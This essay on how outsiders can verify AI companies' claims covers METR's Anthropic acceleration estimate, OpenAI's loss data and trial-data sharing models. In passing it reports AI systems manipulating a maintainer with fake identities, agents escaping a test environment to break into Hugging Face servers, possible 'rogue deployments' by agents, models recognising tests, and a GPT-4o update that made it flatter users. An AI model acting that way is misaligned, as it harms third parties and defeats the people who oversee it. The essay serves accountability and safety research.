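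Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On that index, the models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included every developer's models, it fell to 1.4.

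METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October. Outsiders have much less evidence for checking this guess. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could list the kinds of evidence removed, such as estimates of progress in algorithms, but could not reveal their content. Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

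Companies do not always redact this much. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the companies' most capable internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main finding was that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning that they would run on their own without anyone at the company knowing. Although this conclusion was unflattering, METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to it. The difference may be that information about the pace of research is more valuable to competitors than information about risk.

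During the autumn assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one of its team members had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR added that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

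People without special access have since re-examined part of the result. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out that the change in Anthropic's trend is visible in the public index, which supports METR's finding that something changed in late 2025. But nostalgebraist doubted the explanation. OpenAI's models had shown a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length, and nobody credited AI assistants for that. Anthropic might have got the same benefit from this kind of training a year later.

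Another user redrew METR's graph in several ways (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). One version, which also fitted well, combined a slope 1.63 times the earlier one with a jump when Anthropic introduced a larger family of models. Others can use the published points to dispute the size of the acceleration, but they cannot settle its cause without the evidence that Anthropic removed.

### What METR calculated from OpenAI's losses

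On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released a set of numbers that companies usually keep to themselves. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. For a test text of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4 and a loss of about 1.39. Lower is better.

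In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Each developer would commit not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) published METR's analysis of the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data covered 13 models since GPT-3.5. Leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model, they fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. On these lines, nine months at the new rate lower the loss by about 0.12, more than it fell in the previous three years.

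This was a secondary analysis of data that OpenAI had chosen to release. METR took the 13 losses as given. OpenAI had measured them on a fixed sample of its own code, which outsiders don't have, and most of the models are available only in versions that had further training. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore recompute the losses, though anyone can refit the lines to them.

Critics raised several doubts about the points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. He also relayed a concern about the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which OpenAI changed with GPT-4o in 2024. If a model has a total loss of 1,000 on a passage, its loss per token is 2.00 when the passage is cut into 500 tokens and 2.08 when it is cut into 480, although the model predicts the passage equally well. An uncorrected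 tokenizer change would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and so make the ratio of seven too high. It would not explain why the loss fell so quickly in 2026.

The LessWrong user gw (2026) raised a different objection in *gw's Shortform*, accepting the numbers but arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements at once, starting with a model in about March 2026. An OpenAI executive had publicly described that model as two years of research coming together. If so, the steep line reflects OpenAI catching up and is of little use for predicting future progress. The 13 points are not enough to distinguish this from a lasting acceleration, and METR asked for more data.

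On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He warned that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. The next day, METR offered a possible explanation for why OpenAI's loss data break with the earlier trend while two broader measures of capability do not. Its hypothesis, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), is that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR published this in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its main reports.

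### Capability and security tests

Some checks need only a public interface. In August 2025, Vincent Cheng and Thomas Kwa of METR replicated a Google DeepMind paper on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. They found evidence that the method also works on other companies' models, which supports the paper's claim more strongly than rerunning its code on the original models would have.

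In other cases a developer's score is accurate but means less than readers may assume. On SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real software problems, and a fix counts as successful if it passes a set of tests. METR reported in March 2026 that the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the passing fixes by recent AI agents. Readers who take the scores as the share of problems solved to a professional standard would therefore overestimate the models.

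The best-known apparent contradiction of a capability claim involves OpenAI's o3 model. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When the model came out in April 2025, the research group Epoch AI tested it and got about 10 percent. But OpenAI had used more computing power in December, and the organisation behind another benchmark confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the one it had tested earlier. Epoch's result gave customers a more accurate idea of what to expect from the product, but it could not show whether the original figure was right, because OpenAI never released the earlier version.

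Government testers have mostly looked for dangerous abilities and security flaws. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day, so a second team can no longer confirm the success rate.

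In a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Bot Mutiny attributes this account to Anthropic and reports that the institute had found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic disclosed this embarrassing result, but under voluntary agreements outsiders cannot know how many others stayed private.

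### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company depend on its employees to explain records and tell them where to look. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about what those employees are allowed to say.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October the company called it a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not disclose what information was involved or what each person had done.

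The researchers gave a different account in a letter and in their own posts, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring. According to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

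The Journal further reported on 22 October that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI regarded Signal as unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule about how to do it. Outsiders cannot judge whether the punishment fitted the offence without seeing the rule and the messages. Whoever was right, an employee who has watched colleagues lose their jobs may now give METR shorter answers, and the three researchers fear that OpenAI's communications about the case have discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said later in October that it was finalising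 contracts with outside assessors. Those contracts could reduce the problem if they state what staff may share and by which channel.

### Models that change or disappear

Withdrawing a model can make an outside check impossible to repeat, even if the check needed nobody's permission. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing computer code. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had relied on it. After complaints, OpenAI agreed to keep Codex available through its researcher programme, so outsiders could still try to repeat those experiments if OpenAI accepted their application.

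A developer can also replace a model without changing its name. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it noticeably more inclined to flatter users. The company began to reverse the update within days. If one team had measured flattery that week, a second team repeating the test in May would have got different results, even with a perfect description of the method.

Developers reduce this problem for paying programmers by offering dated versions, or snapshots, that are supposed to stay fixed. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou used two snapshots of GPT-4 to show that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84 percent in March to 51 percent in June. They could make the comparison because OpenAI still offered both snapshots. People testing the consumer app usually can't choose the version or find out exactly which one they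 are using.

Companies eventually retire model snapshots too. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates for its models in advance, which gives researchers time to finish an experiment but doesn't help someone who questions the results two years later. In November 2025, Anthropic made a stronger commitment to keep the weights of every model it releases, and of those it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. A later team could in principle study the same model, but the promise doesn't give outsiders a right to use the weights. It also doesn't clearly cover the intermediate versions needed for a before-and-after comparison.

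Measurements by evaluators who work inside a company are also hard for others to repeat. METR's estimate for Anthropic includes scores from models that the company never released, so another team could not repeat the measurements without Anthropic's consent.

### What regulators can inspect, and what auditors want

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to demand documents and information from companies that supply general-purpose AI models in Europe. If this material is not enough to establish whether a company is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk at European level, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For this, it can request access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including the source code. It can also require the developer to restrict or withdraw a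 model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are stronger than METR's, but they serve a narrower purpose, which is to check whether a company is obeying the Act. The Act does not require every published research claim to be correct. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so it could learn that a claim is wrong without publishing the evidence. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is debatable how far the Commission can inspect models that a developer uses only internally. Much of METR's work at Anthropic concerned such models.

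Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to use independent evaluators for the most capable models, with exceptions such as when they cannot find a qualified one. They also agree to give some evaluators free access after release, including to versions with fewer safeguards. In the United States, California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but does not require them to use any.

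METR wants to work with developers to produce evidence on three questions. The first is about alignment, including what can be learned from a company's internal incidents and whether its training may be suppressing signs of worse behaviour. The second is whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without being caught, and the third is how much AI is speeding up the company's research. This work would provide information that no public interface can. It would still require the developer's consent, and METR or a similar group would need enough skilled people to do it at several companies.

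The proposal to limit models by their pretraining loss would need a different kind of check. A developer that had promised to stop at a certain loss would have a reason to report a higher loss than its model had reached. An auditor would have to run the models on test text the developer had not seen, and make sure the developer had submitted its best model. Neither OpenAI's release nor Anthropic's lets anyone do this yet.

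Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Developers make verification harder by promising in their safety policies to act "as appropriate". An auditor with the right models and test could check a claim that a training method cut deceptive answers from 8 percent to 1 percent, but two competent auditors could see the same evidence and still disagree about whether catastrophic risk is "very low".

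## What carries over from trial data to AI models

Writers who want outsiders to check AI companies often point to medicine, but they usually mean the drug regulator, not the platforms that share trial data. A commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that drug companies do not make the final decision on whether their trial results justify approval. It supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would license independent organisations to verify AI developers' work. An article in Tech Policy Press makes a similar comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and adds that private companies control much of the data and computing power an outside auditor would need. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering approval regulation, under which developers would need official permission for their most capable models.

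Others doubt that the comparison fits. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would work poorly for AI models, partly because it is hard to define the product that needs approval. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, proposes a way to audit AI developers that draws on food safety, aviation, financial auditing and penetration testing, in which experts attack a computer system with its owner's permission. It mentions drug approval only as history, noting that approval became mandatory in the United States after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937.

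Outsiders can use a trial data platform to check whether a published claim is right. That is closer to what they want to know about research on closed models than what regulators decide in an approval, which is whether a company may sell a product.

### Matching the parts

| Drug trials | Closed models | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-level data | Transcripts, scores and logs from an evaluation | A developer can produce more of them at any time |
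| The drug itself | The model's weights | Anyone who copies the weights has the product |
| Statistical analysis plan | An evaluation plan registered in advance | A developer can try out the test before registering it |
| Independent broker | An access body | It would need computing power as well as files |
| Drug regulator | The EU's AI Office and government testing institutes | They do not routinely re-analyse developers' results |

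A model's weights are more like the drug in a trial than like patient-level data, though companies guard weights and patient data alike. The records of an evaluation are more like the patients' files. Suppose a developer reports that deceptive answers fell from 8 percent to 1 percent after training. It asked the model 1,000 questions before the training and 1,000 afterwards, and an automatic grader marked 80 of the earlier answers and 10 of the later ones as deceptive. A second team could read the transcripts and grade them again. If it found 40 more deceptive answers among the later ones and no more among the earlier ones, the rate after training would be 5 percent.

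Study 329 miscoded suicidal events, which the re-analysts noticed because they could read what the investigators had written. A table of scores would hide similar errors in an AI evaluation. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its safety results, found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it. An access body should therefore first ask for transcripts, which are also much less dangerous to share than weights.

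Checking some claims, such as those about what happens inside a model, requires access to the model itself. The training data are a poor substitute. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that the same data can produce many different models, depending on other choices made during training.

A registered evaluation would serve the same purpose as the statistical analysis plan. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that, before deciding whether to release a model, developers record which harms they will test for, how rare a failure the test should detect, how they will sample, and what result would change their decision. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds a rule familiar from medicine, that researchers who have to change the primary outcome after seeing the data should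 report both analyses. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* describes preregistration as virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation. Without a dated plan, an outsider could not tell whether the outcomes had been changed, as they were in Study 329.

Registration is also weaker evidence for a model evaluation than for a trial. A sponsor can hardly run a 600-patient trial in secret and register the plan after seeing the result, but a developer can run several versions of an evaluation overnight and register the one that looks best. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that independent bodies keep some test material under controlled access. This would make it harder for developers to try out an evaluation before registering it, as would logs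 of every earlier run.

No organisation yet brokers access across AI developers. *After the Award* (2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to AI tools or computing power, and OpenAI or Anthropic ran six of them. The proposal closest to YODA is in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which proposes that universities or the National AI Research Resource, a US public programme, review researchers for access. It also suggests independent appeals for researchers whose accounts a developer suspends.

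The tests of independence for trial gatekeepers would apply to such a body, but they leave out computing power. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes. Evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on someone else's infrastructure had at most partial independence. In one 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. The study relies on published documents, so it may have missed undocumented work.

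A statistician can analyse the heart-failure trial on an ordinary computer, but a team studying a large model needs expensive machines. If the developer supplies them, it could watch the work or withdraw the machines halfway through. The access body should control the machines, or at least have a contract that guarantees access to them until the project ends.

### Fresh questions and disappearing models

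Anyone with access to an AI model can query it again, but nobody can go back to the 33 patients who dropped out of the heart-failure trial and ask what happened to them. Cen and Alur consider the ability to query a system a major advantage, because auditors can choose their own inputs, test a system before its release, and reuse a test when the developer changes the design. They add that a company's recruiters could misreport their preferences during an audit, whereas an AI system's outputs are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice.

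That guarantee now looks too strong, because METR found that recent models increasingly recognise what kind of test they are taking. Still, a second team can often collect new evidence about a model's behaviour in a day, so outsiders are better able to check claims of this kind about models than about drugs.

Researchers need to know exactly what they are querying. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have swapped in weaker or compressed models at busy times without telling evaluators, and that updates during a test have invalidated earlier results. Providers can also remove settings. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the newest version of its interface rejects the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, so researchers can no longer set it to match an earlier experiment.

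The larger problem is that companies retire their models. Siebert's team waited a median of 253 days for trial data, and a quarter of its successful requests took more than 469 days. The table applies those waits to four models, using the retirement dates published by Anthropic and OpenAI and assuming that a team applies on the day each model comes out.

| Model | Days available | Days left after a 253-day wait | Days left after a 469-day wait |
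|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 365 | 112 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 427 | 174 | None |
| GPT-5 | 491 | 238 | 22 |
| o3 | 604 | 351 | 135 |

Few teams would apply that early. A team that took three months to notice a doubtful claim about Opus 4.1 and write a proposal would have had about three weeks left for the work after a typical wait. OpenAI will shut down o3 on 11 December 2026, and from then on nobody will be able to repeat Epoch AI's mathematics test of it through the standard interface.

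The comparison is rough, because some of the delay in Siebert's project came from the researchers' own lawyers and an access body might be quicker. But Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and YODA aims to take that long to provide access after a request. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its main models but sometimes only two weeks for previews. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) had already criticized how often older models become unavailable just when researchers want to compare them with newer ones.

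### Privacy, trade secrets and misuse

Trial platforms restrict access largely to protect patients. Privacy rules can remove details that a re-analyst needs, but they apply whether or not the published claim is right. Restrictions on AI models can instead protect trade secrets, which belong to the company whose claim is in question. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence on the pace of Anthropic's research because the details could help other developers. That may be entirely true, but a company with a weak claim could give the same reason.

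The risk of misuse is closer to the privacy risk in trial data, since the harm would fall on people other than the developer. Someone who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an unsolved question how different kinds of access affect the risks of theft and misuse, so nobody can yet offer developers a level of access that has been tested and found safe.

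An access body should make developers say which of these grounds they rely on, because the remedies differ. A trade secret usually loses value as competitors catch up, so a developer could release the evidence after a year or two. Waiting does not make it safe to release a patient's diagnosis or instructions for making a weapon. For material that must remain closed, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to read the full version and state whether the redactions are reasonable, as METR has done for one of Anthropic's reports.

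The law often protects companies' trade secrets. Cen and Alur point out that the risk assessment rules in California's privacy act do not require a business to divulge them. An access body would therefore need developers to waive some of this protection by contract.

### The missing regulator

The trial platforms could get by with very few re-analyses partly because the FDA had already examined the patient-level data behind many important claims. Most AI claims have had no comparable review.

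Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Under draft rules for the Office's own model evaluations, a request for access could cover a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

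Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, doubts that access will be enough, because developers still partly decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The FDA is in a stronger position, since it can tell a sponsor that the outcome the sponsor chose will not support approval.

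An access body for AI would therefore have more to do than YODA had. If it checked well under 1 percent of claims, as outsiders had on the trial platforms by the end of 2019, no outsider would have examined the internal evidence for most of the others.

### When outsiders make the discovery

Suppose an outside team works with a closed model's weights in a secure research environment and reports that a safety method fails. Everyone else then has to decide whether to believe that team. The trial record is much less useful here, because all the systematic samples tested the original trial's claim and none re-analysed a paper that outsiders had written from platform data.

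Indirect evidence suggests that papers with new findings need checking too. None of the YODA articles that Vazquez's team examined fully matched the original request. Siebert's re-analyst at first included patients who had never been randomised, an error that might have gone unnoticed without a published result to compare against. A team with a new finding has no earlier result to use for this comparison.

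The developer could check the finding, but it has an interest in the answer. The Study 329 team published enough material for readers to follow much of its work without access to the data. A secure environment for models could automatically record every query, output and program. A later team could re-analyse these records and would need the weights only to repeat the experiment. The access body should approve this second team under the same contract, without asking the developer again.

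### Drawing claims at random

Published re-analyses of trials changed the conclusion about a third of the time, whereas 18 of 21 conclusions held in the one random sample from the platforms. An access body that waits for requests will mostly hear about claims that people already doubt. It should also choose some claims at random to learn about the rest.

Suppose that 10 percent of a developer's claims are wrong and the access body draws 30 at random from a long list. The chance that all 30 are right is 0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times. The chance of drawing at least one wrong claim is therefore

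1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

or about 96 percent. If the developer chooses the 30, the calculation no longer holds. A developer with 300 claims, 270 of them right, could easily fill the sample with right ones if it knows where the weak spots are, and the chance of including a wrong one could be zero.

Refusals also reduce the chance of finding a wrong claim. If the developer supplied evidence for only five of the 30 claims, close to the share Siebert's team received, the chance that those five included a wrong claim would fall to 41 percent, even if the refusals had nothing to do with which claims were wrong. The checks must also be able to recognise a wrong claim. If they caught only half of the wrong claims they examined, the chance of catching at least one in the full sample of 30 would be 79 percent.

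If all 30 claims held, the lower 95 percent limit for the confirmation rate would be 88 percent. The three completed trial studies also confirmed 30 out of 30, but their limit applies only to trials whose sponsors shared data. The limit for the 30 claims would apply to the whole list if they were drawn at random and there were no refusals. An access body can choose its sample size the way Siebert and colleagues did, who chose 62 trials so that they could estimate the reproducible share to within about 12 percentage points.

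A lottery would probably have missed Study 329, though. People re-examined that trial, Medtronic's bone-growth protein and oseltamivir because somebody was suspicious, and a random sample of 30 can't replace informed critics. The body should therefore also accept requests to check specific claims, and report those results separately from the random sample's. It could also give important claims a higher chance of selection, provided it publishes the chances.

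Listing the claims to verify is harder. Brundage and colleagues say that companies have rarely made safety claims specific enough to verify. YODA had an easier version of this problem. Ross and colleagues describe how it and its partners agreed at the start of each partnership which trials were in scope. A developer could likewise agree to list every numerical result in its papers and model reports. That list would leave out vague claims, so some developers might make their claims vaguer.

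### Paying for checks, and for a second team

Very few of the papers from the trial platforms were re-analyses, so opening access is not enough to get research checked, and someone also has to pay for the work. The body that grants access to the models could pay a fixed fee for a finished re-analysis, whatever its result, and ask a journal to accept the plan in advance, as one journal did for Siebert's team.

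The source of funding could still bias the work. Brundage and colleagues note that the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An auditor in that position has a lot to lose by upsetting its client. Brundage and colleagues discuss payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the whole industry, but recommend none of these because there is little evidence on how well they work. A levy seems the best fit here, since no single developer could punish a critical team by cutting its budget. It would require a law or an unusually broad agreement. Until a levy exists, charitable money is probably safer than fees from the company under review.

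Some claims need checking by more than one team, as the York and Oregon reviews of Medtronic's protein showed. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving also varied widely with the assumptions. A second team with the same internal evidence could have shown how much the central estimate depended on METR's choices.

Skilled people are scarce, so assigning two teams to every claim could halve the number of claims checked. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialist organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff. One team is enough to check whether a fixed test gives the reported score. The body should save the second team for claims that depend on judgements such as how to define deception or which models to compare.

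### Keeping the exact version

YODA lets researchers return to the data for five years to verify what they published. A developer whose claim is on the list should keep the exact model for at least as long, along with any earlier versions used for comparison and the software that ran the evaluation.

Developers can reasonably object to the cost. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number. But that is the cost of running them for the public, and Anthropic describes its promise to preserve weights as a small, low-cost step. A developer could store the old version and load it only when a team has approval.

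Two AI companies already offer limited access to retired models. Anthropic provides Opus 3 through its interface on request, though it has not promised to do the same for every model. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after it shuts down a model. Neither offer gives critics a right to use the model. Keeping a stored copy also adds to the risk of theft.

Keeping a model's weights also does not preserve every kind of experiment. OpenAI is closing its self-serve system for fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers will be unable to start new jobs there. A team would need special permission to repeat a fine-tuning experiment, even if the original model were still running.

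### The final say and the record of refusals

CSDR's panel approved most of the proposals it saw, but sponsors turned down more than half of the enquiries about trials that were not on the portal's list. A review panel has little authority if the company decides what goes on the list. An access body for AI should have the final say on requests and should itself apply the rules for what is listed.

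Developers may refuse to join on those terms. They could argue that a panel of academics is unqualified to judge whether an experiment might help someone build a weapon, and they would often be right. A government institute with the relevant expertise could decide that question, within a deadline and before the panel considers the scientific case. The developer should not be able to veto a request merely because it competes with a paper the company plans to write, a ground that some CSDR sponsors have used.

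Johnson & Johnson's long partnership with YODA shows that a large company can let an outsider make the final decision on access to its data. AI developers have more to fear from a leak, however, and may agree only if the law requires it or large customers press for it. A body that developers join voluntarily might have to begin with transcripts and retired models.

The body should publish every refusal and the reason for it. CSDR's list of refusals helped sponsors by showing that most of the reasons were mundane. A developer might worry that a notice would reveal an unannounced model or a security weakness, but the body could publish the category of reason immediately and the details later. It should also record withdrawals and ask researchers why they withdrew, since some may have learned that the developer would not give them what they needed.
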